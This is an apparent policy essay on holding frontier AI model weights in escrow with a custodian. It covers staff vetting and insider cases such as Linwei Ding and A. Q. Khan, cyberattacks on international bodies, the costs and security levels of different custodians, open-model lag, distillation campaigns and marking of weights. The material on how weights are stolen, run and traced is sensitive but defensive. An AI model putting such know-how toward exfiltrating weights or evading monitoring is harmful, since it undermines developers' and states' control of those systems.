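National programmes start with a security clearance. An American who needs top-secret access lists past homes, jobs, debts, foreign relatives and foreign travel. Investigators check the list against police, credit and immigration records and interview people who know the applicant. An official then decides whether anything they found would give a foreign intelligence service leverage over the applicant.

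A security clearance is a prediction about how someone will behave, and people can change after it is granted. American agencies used to repeat the investigation every five years or so, but now continuously run automated checks of criminal, financial and travel records. For staff who handle nuclear weapons, the armed forces add medical and behavioural checks, and a commander can take someone off duty the same day because of a drinking problem or a family crisis.

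Separation of duties and two-person control limit the damage when vetting fails. The administrator who runs a system can't edit the logs of his own actions, and nobody can open a safe or change critical software alone. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator's rights, copied a large store of documents from the US National Security Agency, and the agency responded by extending two-person control to its administrators.

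Prosecution is the last resort. The prospect of decades in prison deters some people, and criminal law also lets investigators read a suspect's messages, trace his money and stop him at the airport.

People still get past all of this. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests during the nine years he sold secrets to Moscow. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes a 2026 case closer to an escrow. Peter Williams was general manager of a company that made hacking tools solely for the US government and select allies. Over three years he took eight components of these tools and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, under written contracts that included payment for follow-on support. His employer lost $35 million. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits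 to Russia* (Uren, 2025) reports that Williams had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, so he had presumably passed strict vetting.

### What an international body has to borrow

A custodian could adopt separation of duties and two-person control from its first day, because neither needs the powers of a state. Vetting staff does need those powers, because an international organisation can ask an applicant for references and a police certificate, but it can't search intelligence files and has no legal right to the applicant's bank or travel records. It depends on governments for this information, usually the applicant's own government.

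Each NATO member state vets its own nationals for security clearance, and the alliance accepts its certificate, so one member's poor vetting can expose everyone's secrets. Herman Simm was spying for Russia while he ran the Estonian defence ministry department that protected NATO documents and handled clearances. Estonian police arrested him in 2008, and a court sentenced him to twelve and a half years in prison. NATO's members are allies, but the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, employs people from more than a hundred countries, and few governments would trust a certificate from a rival's security service.

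Even a government willing to clear a custodian's staff may take too long. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) calls American clearance procedures too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many foreigners in posts it could not easily fill with citizens. A custodian could tolerate delay better than a developer, because it needs fewer people and isn't racing competitors, but it would need foreign staff even more.

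The custodian would also have to leave prosecution to its host or to the suspect's own country. In 1978 the FBI arrested two Soviet employees of the UN Secretariat who had tried to buy American naval secrets. Their posts gave them no immunity for spying, and a court sentenced each to fifty years. The United States exchanged them for imprisoned dissidents the following year, and a long sentence is less of a deterrent to spies whose government is prepared to bargain for their release.

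Treaties normally bar the host country's police from entering a UN body's premises without its consent. A custodian would want the same legal protection from its host, but would then need its own armed guards or a standing agreement that lets police respond to an alarm. Immunity can also hide failures. Intruders broke into dozens of servers at UN offices in Geneva and Vienna in 2019, and the UN did not tell the public until journalists obtained an internal report in January 2020. An escrow treaty should oblige the custodian to report breaches to depositors and beneficiary states, because national disclosure laws might not apply to it.

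### Quotas and inspectors

Under the UN Charter, competence and integrity come first in hiring, but staff should also come from as many regions as possible. The UN gives each member state a target range of posts. Beneficiary states would probably press for something similar at a weight custodian, since a state that fears abandonment will want its own people on the staff.

Rival intelligence services have used such posts before. A US Senate committee reported in 1985 that about a quarter of the Soviet staff in the UN Secretariat were intelligence officers. An agent can also enter under another country's quota. In June 2022 Dutch intelligence announced that it had stopped Sergey Cherkasov, a Russian military intelligence officer, from taking up an internship at the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which had accepted him. He had spent years building a false identity as a Brazilian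 and had earned an American master's degree under it.

Staff who are honest when they join can come under pressure later, especially if they have family in a country whose government can threaten them. China's 2017 intelligence law also obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. Excluding some nationalities would reduce this risk, but it would not have excluded Simm or Williams, who both came from countries that any Western custodian would trust.

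The number of people with access affects the risk more sharply when two of them must act together. Suppose each person has a 1 in 500 chance per year of becoming a foreign agent, independently of the others, and a deposit stays sensitive for five years. These assumptions are illustrative because nobody publishes such a rate.

| People with access | Chance of at least one agent | Chance of at least two |
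|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 0.4% |
| 40 | 33% | 6% |
| 100 | 63% | 26% |

If quotas increase the team from 10 people to 40, having one agent on it becomes three and a half times as likely, and having two becomes fourteen times as likely. Two-person control therefore loses much of its value in a large team. The last column overstates the danger in that two agents of different services would be unlikely to cooperate or even know of each other, but understates it in that an agent already in place can help his service pick the next recruit.

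An international body can pair staff whose governments distrust each other, an advantage that a national facility lacks. Argentina and Brazil's joint nuclear inspectorate uses a related method, sending each country's inspectors to the other's sites. A custodian could schedule shifts so that no two people on a shift come from the same country or from close allies. It could also limit nationality quotas to its governing board and to posts without access to the vault, and keep the team with access as small as the work allows.

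Inspections would let even more people into the building. If twenty beneficiary states each sent two inspectors a year, forty outsiders would visit annually, and they might be different people each year. Most would see only sealed drives, but they would learn the guards' routines and meet the staff. States can refuse individual IAEA inspectors, and Iran used this power in 2023 to exclude several experienced ones. A depositor's home government would probably demand a similar veto over visitors to the vault, which would annoy the states the visits are meant to reassure. A small permanent team that reported to all beneficiary states would expose the custodian to fewer outsiders.

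### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is unusually well documented for an insider case at a leading AI developer. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential material on its AI data centres for his job. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024, says he copied this material to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. Over the same period he was negotiating with one Chinese technology company and preparing to found another.

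The stolen files described Google's AI chips, a network card, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges did not concern model weights. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and the US Department of Justice later raised the figure to over 1,000. The trial evidence covered more than two thousand pages of trade secrets, according to the department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

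Google discovered Ding's theft about nineteen months after his first upload. According to The Wire China, which reported on the trial, the company nearly missed it altogether. In early December 2023 Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, and an investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case. Three weeks later an outsider told Google that Ding had presented his own company to investors in Beijing. The staff searched his records only after this tip, and found the other files he had uploaded.

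Ding was in China during the interview, but he had arranged for an intern to scan his badge at the office. Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) lists scans on 4, 6 and 8 December, so the door system recorded him in California on the day of the interview. His laptop's network address showed that he was in China, but nobody compared it with the badge scans. He had also copied the documents in a way that removed the labels Google's monitoring software looked for. That software recorded six million uploads and downloads a day across the company.

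A storage-only custodian would find this kind of monitoring much easier. A sealed vault might produce only a few dozen door openings and system events a month, so two people could read every record and compare each badge scan with the guard's note of who came in. The weights are also harder to remove than Ding's documents. RAND observes that an engineer can remember a model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, but nobody can memorise a trillion weights.

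A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge overturned the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood. No evidence at the trial showed that he had passed the documents to anyone.

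On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the standard range for his offence as zero to six months, which his prison term exceeds. It also reports a $25,000 fine, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

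A state that recruits an insider will often work through a private company, which makes the state's involvement hard to prove in court. An escrow treaty could partly solve this by requiring members to make unauthorised copying of deposited weights a serious crime, whoever benefits from it. Suspects could still flee beyond the courts' reach. When the FBI searched Ding's house, he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day.

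### Attacks on international organisations

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the ban on such weapons, escaped an attack in 2018 with help from its host country, the Netherlands. Four Russian military intelligence officers parked a car full of electronic equipment at a hotel beside its headquarters in The Hague and prepared to break into its network, according to Dawn's *Dutch 'thwart Russian cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog'* (2018). ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018) reports that Dutch military intelligence stopped them on 13 April with help from a sister service and Britain. The Netherlands expelled the four officers, and nothing suggests that they obtained any data in this attempt.

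The OPCW's own defences barely feature in this account. In its public statement, the OPCW (2018) describes the Netherlands as responsible for protecting its headquarters. It also says Dutch officials briefed it on the operation on 4 October, the day the Netherlands made the operation public and nearly six months after the event, though they may have told it more in private before then. An organisation whose host country had a weaker intelligence service, or sympathised with the attackers, would have had to notice the car on its own.

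In November 2021 intruders entered the servers of the International Committee of the Red Cross through a flaw in login software that its staff had not yet patched. The staff discovered the intrusion seventy days later, in January 2022. The servers held personal details of more than 515,000 people, including missing persons, detainees and families separated by war, and the organisation had to assume that the intruders had copied the details. It took the system offline, which interrupted the tracing of missing relatives. The attackers had written some of their tools specifically for these servers, which suggests a capable and determined group, but the Red Cross never publicly named a culprit. No one is known to have published or sold the data.

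The International Criminal Court (ICC) suffered two attacks in less than two years. Its prosecutor warned in August 2023 that the court could be vulnerable to hacking, according to Steinbrecher's *ICC data breach (2023)*. The court detected an intrusion the following month and later said its purpose was espionage, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Latest cyber-attack 'contained', says ICC* (2025). What the intruders took is not public. The International Criminal Court's *ICC detects and contains new sophisticated cyber security incident* (2025) says that the court's alert system quickly discovered a second attack in late June 2025 and that staff contained it. The response may reflect improvements made after 2023, but the court did not publish the method or the extent of any loss, as The Independent's *International Criminal Court hit with cyber security attack* (2025) noted.

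The IAEA has had small breaches and at least one serious one. In November 2012 hackers published contact details of more than a hundred nuclear experts, taken from a server the agency no longer used. In the more serious case, the agency concluded in 2025 that Iran had obtained and studied highly confidential IAEA documents years earlier. How Iran got them is not public. Iran was under IAEA inspection, so its position was much like that of a beneficiary state that secretly gains access to a custodian's files.

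All these attacks were on office networks, which hundreds of people use every day to exchange email and documents. None targeted anything like an offline vault, so they provide little evidence of how well an international body could guard one. They do show that powerful states regard such organisations as legitimate targets and that outsiders rarely learn the full loss. A weight custodian would also have an office network, with staff records, rosters, building plans and travel bookings for couriers. A thief could use these files to work out whom to approach and when, so the custodian would have to protect them almost as carefully as the weights.

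### NATO's bombs and papers

NATO's nuclear arrangements are a closer parallel to a vault for AI weights. The United States keeps roughly a hundred nuclear bombs at air bases in Europe, including in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands. Allied pilots could drop some of them in wartime, but until then American troops keep the bombs in underground vaults, and each bomb has a lock that needs an American code. No one is known to have stolen one in more than sixty years.

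A 2008 US Air Force review found that most of the European sites fell short of Pentagon security standards. In 2010 peace activists climbed the fence at Kleine Brogel in Belgium and walked around the base for about an hour before a guard stopped them. In 2021 the investigative group Bellingcat found that soldiers had been memorising details of the vaults, including camera positions and passwords, with flashcard apps that anyone could search online.

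NATO's nuclear sharing arrangement works largely because NATO itself does not hold the bombs. The United States provides the custodians, the codes and the vetting, and the allies provide aircraft and some of the guards. This protects the bombs from theft but gives the allies no independent access, so it would not solve the problem escrow is meant to solve.

NATO's record with documents is worse, and documents are more like weights because a spy can copy them and put them back. Rainer Rupp, an official at NATO headquarters in Brussels, passed thousands of pages to East Germany between 1977 and 1989, including some of the alliance's most secret assessments. German police arrested him only in 1993, after East Germany had collapsed and its agents were being identified from its files.

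### Urenco and A. Q. Khan

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together. These machines enrich uranium for power stations and can also enrich it for bombs. The three governments supervise the technology through a joint committee and common security rules, while a company, Urenco, runs the plants. Urenco has operated for more than fifty years, and its structure is probably the closest existing model for a weight custodian that several states own and a company manages.

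Urenco's worst security failure began in 1972, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. The firm obtained a clearance for him after fairly light checks. In 1974 Khan spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant translating secret German centrifuge designs into Dutch for the partner. A colleague, Frits Veerman, noticed classified drawings at Khan's home and reported his suspicions. The firm moved Khan to less sensitive work in 1975. He left for Pakistan that December with copies of designs and a list of suppliers.

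Pakistan used the designs to build its own enrichment plant and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea before investigators exposed it in 2003 and 2004. A Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983 and sentenced him to four years, but an appeal court quashed the verdict because prosecutors had not served the summons properly. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, later said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to arrest Khan because it wanted to watch him. If he was right, the failure to stop Khan was partly due to a decision by intelligence services with other aims, and similar decisions could harm a weight custodian that relied on such services.

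A second leak followed around 1990, when former employees of a German centrifuge contractor sold designs to Iraq. In both cases the thieves worked for suppliers rather than Urenco. A weight custodian would therefore need to apply its vetting to every firm that installs, repairs or cleans its equipment, and avoid giving temporary helpers access just because a job is urgent.

Khan still needed suppliers, engineers and several years to turn stolen drawings into enriched uranium, and Western governments had many chances to block his purchases. A thief could run a stolen model within days, so a weight custodian with the same level of protection as Urenco would be in a worse position.

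Urenco has since found a way to supply centrifuges without revealing their design. A joint company makes them for plants in France and the United States under what the industry calls a black-box arrangement, in which the plant's owner can run the machines but only the maker's cleared staff may see inside them. No theft on the scale of Khan's has come to light under this system. This is encouraging evidence for the sealed weight modules described earlier, although Urenco's customers are friendly states that want to keep their contracts.

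### Three kinds of custodian

States could create a new international organisation to hold the weights, use a facility that belongs to one state, or contract a company. In its plan for an international AI project, Forethought expects that having more participants would make information security harder than in a purely American project, but that government involvement would improve on private developers' security. The table covers the same issues for a custodian of escrowed weights.

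| | International organisation | State facility | Contracted company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Depends on members' certificates | Full national clearance | National clearance if the host sponsors it |
| Choice of staff | Quotas and political pressure | Usually citizens only | Free within the law, and able to pay more |
| Threat intelligence | What members choose to share | Direct, including secret intercepts | Commercial reports, plus what the host shares |
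| Prosecution | By the host or the suspect's state | By the state itself | By the host |
| Main weakness | Many states with access | Owner can take or block the deposit | Home government's orders, sale or bankruptcy |

Threat intelligence is the hardest item to replace. A company can buy reports on known hacking groups, but the OPCW's escape depended on a state service that knew four officers had arrived and what they intended. No organisation can buy that kind of intelligence, and members might hesitate to share it with a body that employs their rivals' citizens, since a warning can reveal how a service learned of the threat.

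Money is a smaller problem for storage. A post staffed around the clock needs 8,760 hours of work a year, or just over five people if each works 1,700 hours after holidays and training. If each of two sites needs twelve such posts for guards, vault staff and monitoring, filling them takes 124 people. With another fifty engineers, counter-intelligence officers and managers, the staff would cost about €23 million a year at €130,000 a head. The OPCW's whole budget is about €80 million.

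Running the model costs far more. The national service in the earlier example used 6,400 accelerators, which would cost €192 million at an assumed €30,000 each, excluding the building and electricity. A state facility could reduce storage costs by using a military site that already has guards. A company could hire specialists faster than a public body with fixed pay scales, but it would charge for the risk.

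### The level each could reach

No one has published a security assessment of any of these custodians. The levels and dates below are inferences from the record above, from the SL5 Task Force's aim of making SL5 available to AI companies by 2028 or 2029, and from how long treaties take. The IAEA, for example, was established in 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it. The table assumes that governments decide to go ahead in early 2027.

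| Custodian | Offline storage | Running the model for users |
|---|---|---|
| New international organisation with its own staff | SL3 by about 2031, SL4 by the mid-2030s | SL3 by the early 2030s |
| Facility of a state with a strong security service | SL4 by about 2028, SL5 around 2030 | SL4 by about 2030 |
| Contracted company with its host's support | SL3 by 2028, SL4 by about 2029 | SL3 by 2029, SL4 in the early 2030s |

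The dates could easily be wrong by several years. The order is more reliable, because a state facility already has the vetting, intelligence and legal powers that the others would have to arrange. An international organisation has no SL5 date because reaching that level would require its members to share their best intelligence and let outsiders vet their citizens, and none of the bodies described here has persuaded its members to do both. A company might reach SL5 if a security agency took it on as a partner, but it would then resemble a privately run state facility.

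A combination could do better than any of them alone. An international organisation could own the deposits and decide on release, while a state with a capable security service stored the encrypted drives at a guarded site and people in other countries held the key shares. The organisation would need only a small staff, few of whom would ever enter the vault. If these arrangements held, the store could plausibly reach SL5 around 2030, though it would still rely on several countries to vet the officials who run key meetings.

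Few states could host the escrow. The host would need an intelligence service able to detect Russian or Chinese operations, and the obvious candidates outside the United States are close American allies such as Britain. Their services rely on American intelligence, which Washington could withhold during a dispute over releasing the weights. A more independent host could better withstand a cutoff, but would probably have less warning of attempted theft.

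## Limiting what a stolen deposit is worth

No custodian can rule out theft, so it also matters how much a thief would gain. Stolen weights are useless without chips to run them, and they lose much of their value once anyone can download an equally good model. A custodian can use both facts to make a deposit less valuable to a thief, but most ways of doing so also make it less valuable to the beneficiary state.

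### Running a stolen model

To run one copy of a stolen model, a thief needs enough chip memory to hold its weights. The Mistral model fills 1,050 gigabytes. NVIDIA's B200 chip has about 180 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them holds 1,440 gigabytes, enough for the weights and the text the model is working on. If the thief halves the size of the file, four chips are enough. At the €30,000 per chip assumed earlier, eight chips cost €240,000, which a well-funded criminal group could afford.

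Serving a country takes far more. If ten million people each receive 20,000 tokens a day and peak demand is three times the average, the service must produce about 6.9 million tokens per second at peak. If one eight-chip server can produce 10,000 tokens per second, the service needs about 700 servers, or 5,600 chips, which cost €168 million before buildings and power. Real servers could be several times faster or slower, depending on the model's design.

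A thief who wants the model for hacking needs nothing on that scale. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt at the 32-step network attack described earlier, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the assumption above, one server could process that many tokens in under three hours and make eight attempts a day.

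A shortage of chips matters more to a company that wants to sell the model. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research institute Epoch AI, says that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with so little computing power would still find it hard to serve many users if they had stolen weights.

The thief also needs software that spreads the model over the chips and feeds it requests. Free programs do this for published models, but may not support a closed model with an unusual design. Someone who stole only the weights from a developer might need skilled engineers to work for weeks to get the model running. A custodian can't count on this obstacle, because the deposit must include working software to be of use to the beneficiary in a crisis. But the custodian can store the software separately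 under another key, so that a thief would at least have to steal both.

### How quickly open models catch up

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI (2026) measured this lag using an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The test was lenient, since the open model had to beat the older model in only 5 per cent of statistical resamplings. When they required the open model to have the higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

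Edwards and Emberson warn that the true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so the four-month gap could be nearer eight months.

AISI found a similar lag in hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI (formerly Zhipu AI) released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the longer simulated attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than another Anthropic model released seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

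These results suggest that most stolen models would stay useful for months rather than years. AISI cautions that the results can't be used to predict when open models will match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April 2026.

### Choosing a deposit lag

Suppose a developer deposits a frontier model *d* months after launch, and open models match it *L* months after launch. The newest deposit then leads the open models by *L* − *d* months. The table uses two values for *L*, the four months that Edwards and Emberson estimated and eight months to allow for the weaker results on private tests. The last column gives the newest Anthropic model that a custodian would have held when Washington cut off access on 12 June 2026.

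| Deposit lag | Lead over open models if *L* = 4 | Lead over open models if *L* = 8 | Newest Anthropic deposit on 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8 months | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 4 months | None | 4 months | Opus 4.6 |
| 12 months | None (8 months behind) | None (4 months behind) | Opus 4 |

With no lag, a thief gets a model at the frontier, and the beneficiary can count on having the same model on the day of the cutoff. Even a one-week lag would have broken this guarantee in June, because Fable 5 was three days old when the order came.

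With a lag of four months, a thief would have got Opus 4.6 in the same month that GLM-5.2, a model with similar hacking ability, became free to download. The escrow's beneficiary would have gained little for the same reason. On Epoch's general index, Opus 4.6 scored 155 and Kimi K2.6, a leading open model released that April, scored 152, but the margins of error overlap.

With a twelve-month lag, the newest deposit would have been Opus 4, which scored 143. Few thieves would go to much trouble to steal it for general use, but most ministries would not want to rely on it either.

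Depositing weights after a lag reduces the thief's gain and the state's guarantee by the same amount. A twelve-month lag protects the deposit mainly by leaving little in it worth stealing, so the beneficiary pays to store models weaker than the ones it can download.

Some measures delay a thief without delaying a release to the beneficiary. A cap of one megabit per second on outgoing data, for example, makes stealing the Mistral model take 97 days, which leaves the thief about 25 days of a four-month lead.

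A lag of a month or two may still be reasonable for a model with new hacking skills. AISI describes the lag of open models as time for defenders to prepare, and a deposit lag could similarly give software makers time to find and repair flaws with the new model before a copy existed outside the developer's control. A state cut off during those weeks would have only the previous model.

Deposits also become outdated during a cutoff, because the developer stops sending new ones. If open models trail the frontier by four months, even a deposit made with no lag is no better than a free model four months into the cutoff. Escrow can therefore get a state through a short interruption or give it time to switch to open models, but it can't keep the state at the frontier for long.

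### Open models as a substitute

An open-weight model gives a state much of what it wants from escrow, with no need for a custodian. The state can run the model on its own chips, keep its data in the country, and rely on a version that the developer can't alter or withdraw. A thief gains nothing by stealing the weights, because they are already public. Open models can also be cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's longer hacking test cost about $85 per attempt with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

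The weakness of this plan is that other people control the supply of open models. Leicht, who writes about AI strategy for middle-sized states, doubts that China will keep releasing strong models once other countries depend on them. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases, and that Meta has gone back and forth. If the best open developers stopped publishing their models, closed models would keep their lead for longer, and a deposit would be more useful to both the beneficiary and a thief.

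A state can download each good open model as it appears, which would give it a fallback a few months behind the frontier even if later releases stopped. Escrow creates another copy of a closed model that could be stolen. To justify that danger, it has to offer more than the open fallback does, and it can do so only with a short deposit lag.

### Old models with dangerous skills

A general index can hide large differences between fields. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives further results from the British and American tests of July 2026. On a benchmark of how far models get in turning software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76 per cent. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed model completed it six or seven times.

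A thief who stole a closed model good at hacking might keep an advantage long after open models had caught up in writing, mathematics and ordinary programming. Some of that advantage would fade as software makers fixed the flaws the model could find, although many organisations are slow to install updates. The model's help with making biological weapons would probably stay dangerous for longer, because no equivalent of a software update can quickly protect a population from a new disease.

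A fixed lag in months is a poor safeguard against this danger. The custodian could instead accept a model only after open models have matched it in every dangerous field, but this rule would exclude the models that states most want for defence, such as Mythos.

### Distillation as another route

A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. Developers routinely use this method, called distillation, to make smaller versions of their own models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

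Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* reports that the joint advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly spread the requests over pools of accounts and used resellers to hide where the requests came from.

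The agencies assess that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker claim than government direction. A Chinese embassy spokesman rejected the accusations as an attack on China's development in AI. Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, but it also has the records of those accounts.

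The advisory calls distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop. Epoch AI gives it a smaller role, estimating that distillation could let a developer get close to the frontier's general abilities with several times less computing, but probably not ten times less. The developer still has to do large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

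Smaller copies are also less capable. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5 per cent on difficult science questions. DeepSeek's distilled copies of it scored 62.1 per cent with 32 billion parameters and 33.8 per cent with 1.5 billion. The White House similarly wrote in an April 2026 memo that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (Defense One, 2026).

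Distillation may also fail to transfer abilities that a developer blocks. Anthropic's filters stop advanced requests for help with hacking, so few such answers would end up in a rival's training data. The American government has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder suggests the filters are one reason why Moonshot's Kimi K3 does well on general tests but poorly on hacking. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Moonshot may simply have trained less on hacking. If the explanation is right, distillation reduces the value of stolen weights much more for ordinary business than for espionage, because a thief with the weights has no filters to get past.

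A custodian that ran a model for a beneficiary state would give distillers another target, and a cap on outgoing data would not stop them. The two-megabit link described earlier can carry 62,500 tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes around 4 billion tokens of text, which would cross that link in about 18 hours, compared with 49 days for the Mistral weights. A single account receiving 50 tokens per second would need two and a half years to collect that much text, so limits on each account would help more than a cap on the link.

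The custodian should check who its users are and look for accounts that run day and night. The American agencies also recommend secretly giving worse answers to suspected distillers. An escrow should not do this, because a beneficiary state has to know it is getting the model it was promised.

### Leaving things out of the deposit

A developer can reduce what a thief learns by depositing only what the beneficiary needs to run the model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues distinguish between the weights, which a thief can use immediately, and the methods behind them, which help a rival for years as it builds its own models. They cite evidence that, from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who steals only the weights does not directly get the future gains from better methods.

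The developer should leave training code, training data and research notes out of the deposit. The beneficiary loses very little, because it can run the model and retrain it for particular tasks without them. However, a thief can still learn some of the developer's methods from the weights, and may learn from the accompanying software how the developer makes the model run quickly. Custodian staff also shouldn't learn the developer's methods during tests, since some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in conversation.

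The developer could also deposit a smaller version of its model. Epoch AI reports that human voters preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, so a small model might be good enough for much of a government's routine work. It would need fewer chips. In the R1 experiment, smaller copies lost the most performance on the hardest tasks, so a small version might be less dangerous if stolen, but it would also be less useful to a cybersecurity agency. Developers would have to test each model, because dangerous skills may not decline in the same way.

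Deleting superseded models helps in a narrower way. A thief who can steal the newest model gains little from older ones, unless one of them has a skill the newest lacks. The main benefit comes from destroying the old key, after which a thief who has copied the encrypted file can no longer decrypt it. If the custodian replaces deposits every four months, the thief has at most four months to get the key. Deletion does nothing about a copy the thief has already decrypted.

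### Marking copies and noticing a theft

A developer can hide a mark in the weights to help trace a stolen copy. It could change a small number of weights slightly, in a different pattern for each recipient, or train the model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt. These marks are also called fingerprints, but they are different from the file fingerprints described earlier. A marked copy would not match the file fingerprint of the developer's own model, so the custodian should check the deposit before anyone adds marks.

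Marks would be most useful after a handover to several states. If a copy turned up on the black market, the mark could show whose copy had leaked, and each recipient would know this in advance. Marks would be much less useful against a foreign intelligence service that ran the model in secret, because nobody outside the service could inspect the file or send the model the secret prompt. A thief can also try to remove a mark by rounding the weights or retraining the model, and someone with two differently marked copies can compare them to find the changes made to mark them.

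Without a mark, a stolen model is hard to recognise from its behaviour. A rival's product might repeat the original's peculiar mistakes, but a model distilled from the original can pick these up too. A sudden series of attacks exploiting flaws that only one model could previously find would be a stronger clue, but the attackers might have found those flaws themselves.

An alarm is useful only if it comes before the stolen model has lost its value. Google took nineteen months to discover Linwei Ding's copying, and in that time open models would probably overtake a stolen set of weights. Detection took seventy days in the Red Cross case, which would leave about seven weeks of a four-month lead. In those weeks, the developer could use its own copy of the model to look for software flaws that the thief might exploit, and warn the software's makers. A custodian should agree on this procedure with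 its depositors beforehand, because negotiating after a theft would take days.

### Guaranteed access without a deposit

A state could do without a custodian and instead negotiate a guarantee that the developer will keep serving it. Leicht recommends agreements in which a state provides computing capacity in return for access to the best models, with both governments backing the deal. He argues that a state can't stockpile AI capability and should buy from several developers in several places. Escrow can be seen as an attempt to stockpile it, but the deposit becomes outdated within months.

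This approach adds no copies for a thief to steal if the developer serves the state from data centres the developer already uses. New data centres on the state's territory would add readable copies, with the same risks as at any other site that runs the model. But they would also give the state some bargaining power, because it could seize the buildings or cut off their electricity, though the developer might erase the weights first.

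Leicht divides the danger to an importing state into higher prices, restricted supply and a complete cutoff. A choice of suppliers helps with the first two but less with a cutoff by Washington, since the leading closed models come from companies under American law. An export order like the one of June 2026 could override a guarantee of access. Leicht accepts that a state can't fully remove this risk and suggests protected national sites for security work and a developer such as Mistral as a shared European fallback.

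Washington could make its guarantee more useful by promising notice before any cutoff. Six months' notice would give a state about as much time with frontier models as a deposit made without lag, and nobody would have to copy the weights. The state could use that time to move to open models. But Washington would probably want an exception for emergencies, and it treated the June cutoff as an emergency. So a notice period would protect states against a slow change of policy, but a state that fears an overnight order would still need a model it could run without American permission.

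## How well developers guard weights today

An escrow would add one more copy of the weights to the many that exist, so its effect on the risk of theft depends on how well developers and their partners protect the other copies. Developers publish security policies and plans far more often than test results. The best evidence about their actual security comes from a few outside estimates and from incidents they had to explain in 2026.

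### What the developers promise

Anthropic has been the most specific about which thieves it aims to stop. In May 2025 it applied protections called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) to its model Claude Opus 4. Anthropic described the security half of ASL-3 as protection against non-state attackers, and expected its first version to have faults.

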